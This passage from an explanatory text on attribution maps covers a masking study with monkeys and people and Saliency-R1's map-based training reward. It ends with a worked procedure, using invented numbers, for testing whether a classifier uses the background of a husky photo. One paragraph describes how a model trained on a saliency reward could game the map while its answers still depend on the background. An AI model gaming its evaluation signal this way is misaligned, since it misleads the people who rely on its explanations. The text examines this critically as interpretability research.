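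The experiment with two macaques was less direct, because they saw only the original pictures. Muzellec and colleagues compared the monkeys' performance on each picture with a network's performance on the masked version. The two matched more closely with masks from the best attribution method than with masks from the worst (p = 0.019). This suggests that the better masks preserve information relevant to the monkeys' performance, but it doesn't show that monkeys could recognise objects from those pixels alone. For the equivalent comparison with people, the paper reports p = 0.009, but the test statistic it gives corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06.

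These results show that people can recognise most of the objects from the selected pixels alone. They do not test whether the maps are faithful to the network, because pixels that trace an object's outline would help people even if the network did not use them. Masks made with an edge filter or a gaze model, with the same number of visible pixels, would be a useful control.

### Training models to have better maps

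If maps reveal what a model uses, one could try to improve the model by rewarding it for better maps. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu et al., 2026) does this with vision-language models that write out their reasoning before answering a question about an image. Its map adds up how much each image token directly contributes, through attention, to the words the model produces. It also follows contributions that pass through the written reasoning to the answer. The reward is the map's score on the energy-based pointing game, which is the share of the map's total that falls inside a box people have drawn around the relevant part of the image. Negative contributions are set to zero before the score is calculated.

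Training used about 8,000 questions. For each question, the model produced eight responses, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The total reward also included points for a correct answer and for the required format.

The maps of the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, improved as follows:

| Model | Share of map inside box | Highest point inside box |
|---|---|---|
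| Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| After training on written examples | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Vision-R1, rewarded without using maps | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Saliency-R1 | 30.1% | 38.6% |

More than half of the improvement in the first measure also appeared in Vision-R1, which had no saliency reward. Adding that reward raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5% compared with Vision-R1.

Training may improve the map without changing what the answer depends on. Suppose a sign in the background contributes 4 units to an answer and an object inside the box contributes 1. The reward, which is the box's share of the total, is 1/5, or 0.2. A token inside the box can hold information about other parts of the image, so training could move the information about the sign into that token. The map would then assign all 5 units to the box and the reward would rise to 1, although the answer would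 still depend on the sign.

Gong and colleagues did test the behaviour separately, by adding noise to the foreground or background of the test images. The drops in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Noise | Original model | Saliency-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker, foreground | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| Weaker, background | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Stronger, foreground | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Stronger, background | 15.4 | 15.4 |

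(These figures assume that the paper's column labels are out of order, because as printed, stronger foreground noise would do less damage than weaker noise.)

The trained model depends more on the foreground, so its behaviour changed as intended. Gong and colleagues also state that background noise harmed it less than it harmed the original model, but their figures don't show this under either reading of the columns. The figures also don't show that the saliency reward caused the change, because Saliency-R1 also had the other training. Running the same noise test on Vision-R1 would help separate the effects of the reward from those of the other training.

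The maps did well on deletion tests, but only on an untrained 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. Training on a map can make it less faithful, so the tests should be repeated on the trained model. The reward assumes that the box contains all the legitimate evidence, so it may penalise a model for using a good clue outside it.

### Testing the claim that a model uses the background

Suppose a vision transformer labels a photo of a husky on snow as "wolf", and its attribution heatmap highlights the snow. The following procedure tests whether the model uses the background. The numbers are invented.

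1. **State the output.** The question is why the network chose "wolf" over "husky", so the output is the difference between the two class scores, $g = z_{\text{wolf}} - z_{\text{husky}}$. Here it is 2.0. If the snow supports the answer "wolf", removing it should lower $g$.

2. **Form the map.** Compute the map for $g$ and select the 20 background patches with the highest positive attribution. Record how much of the image the background covers. If it covers 55% of the image and receives 60% of the attribution, the map hardly favours it.

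3. **Choose a matched control.** Select 20 other background patches with low attribution but similar brightness, contrast and distance from the centre. Do this before running any removal test, so that the results can't influence the choice.

4. **Intervene on both regions.** Remove the marked patches $R$, restore them, and then remove the control patches $C$. The extra effect of the marked patches is

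$$D = g(x_{-C}) - g(x_{-R})$$

5. **Vary the replacement.** Repeat the test with several replacements, including one that changes the pixels but preserves the content, such as snow from another photograph:

| Replacement | $g$ without marked patches | $g$ without control patches | Extra effect $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Attention mask | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Different snow | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
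| Grass | −0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Covering patches in black changes the answer to "husky" wherever the patches are, so it shows little about the snow. Replacing the marked snow with different snow has almost no effect, which suggests that editing the patches does little damage by itself. The attention mask gives the best estimate of what the marked snow contributes. Replacing the snow with grass has a larger effect, but part of that effect may come from the grass adding evidence for "husky" rather than from the loss of the snow.

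If $D$ had been close to zero with every replacement, the remaining snow might have made up for the missing patches. Removing the whole background would test this. Showing the background without the dog would test whether the background alone is enough to produce the answer "wolf".

6. **Report the effect.** Repeat the procedure on many photographs chosen in advance, and report the average and spread of $D$ for each replacement, along with how often the answer changed. A suitable statement would be: "In 200 photographs of huskies on snow, masking the 20 highest-ranked background patches lowered the wolf–husky score difference by 0.9 more than masking matched patches (standard deviation 0.7), and changed the answer in 12% of photographs."
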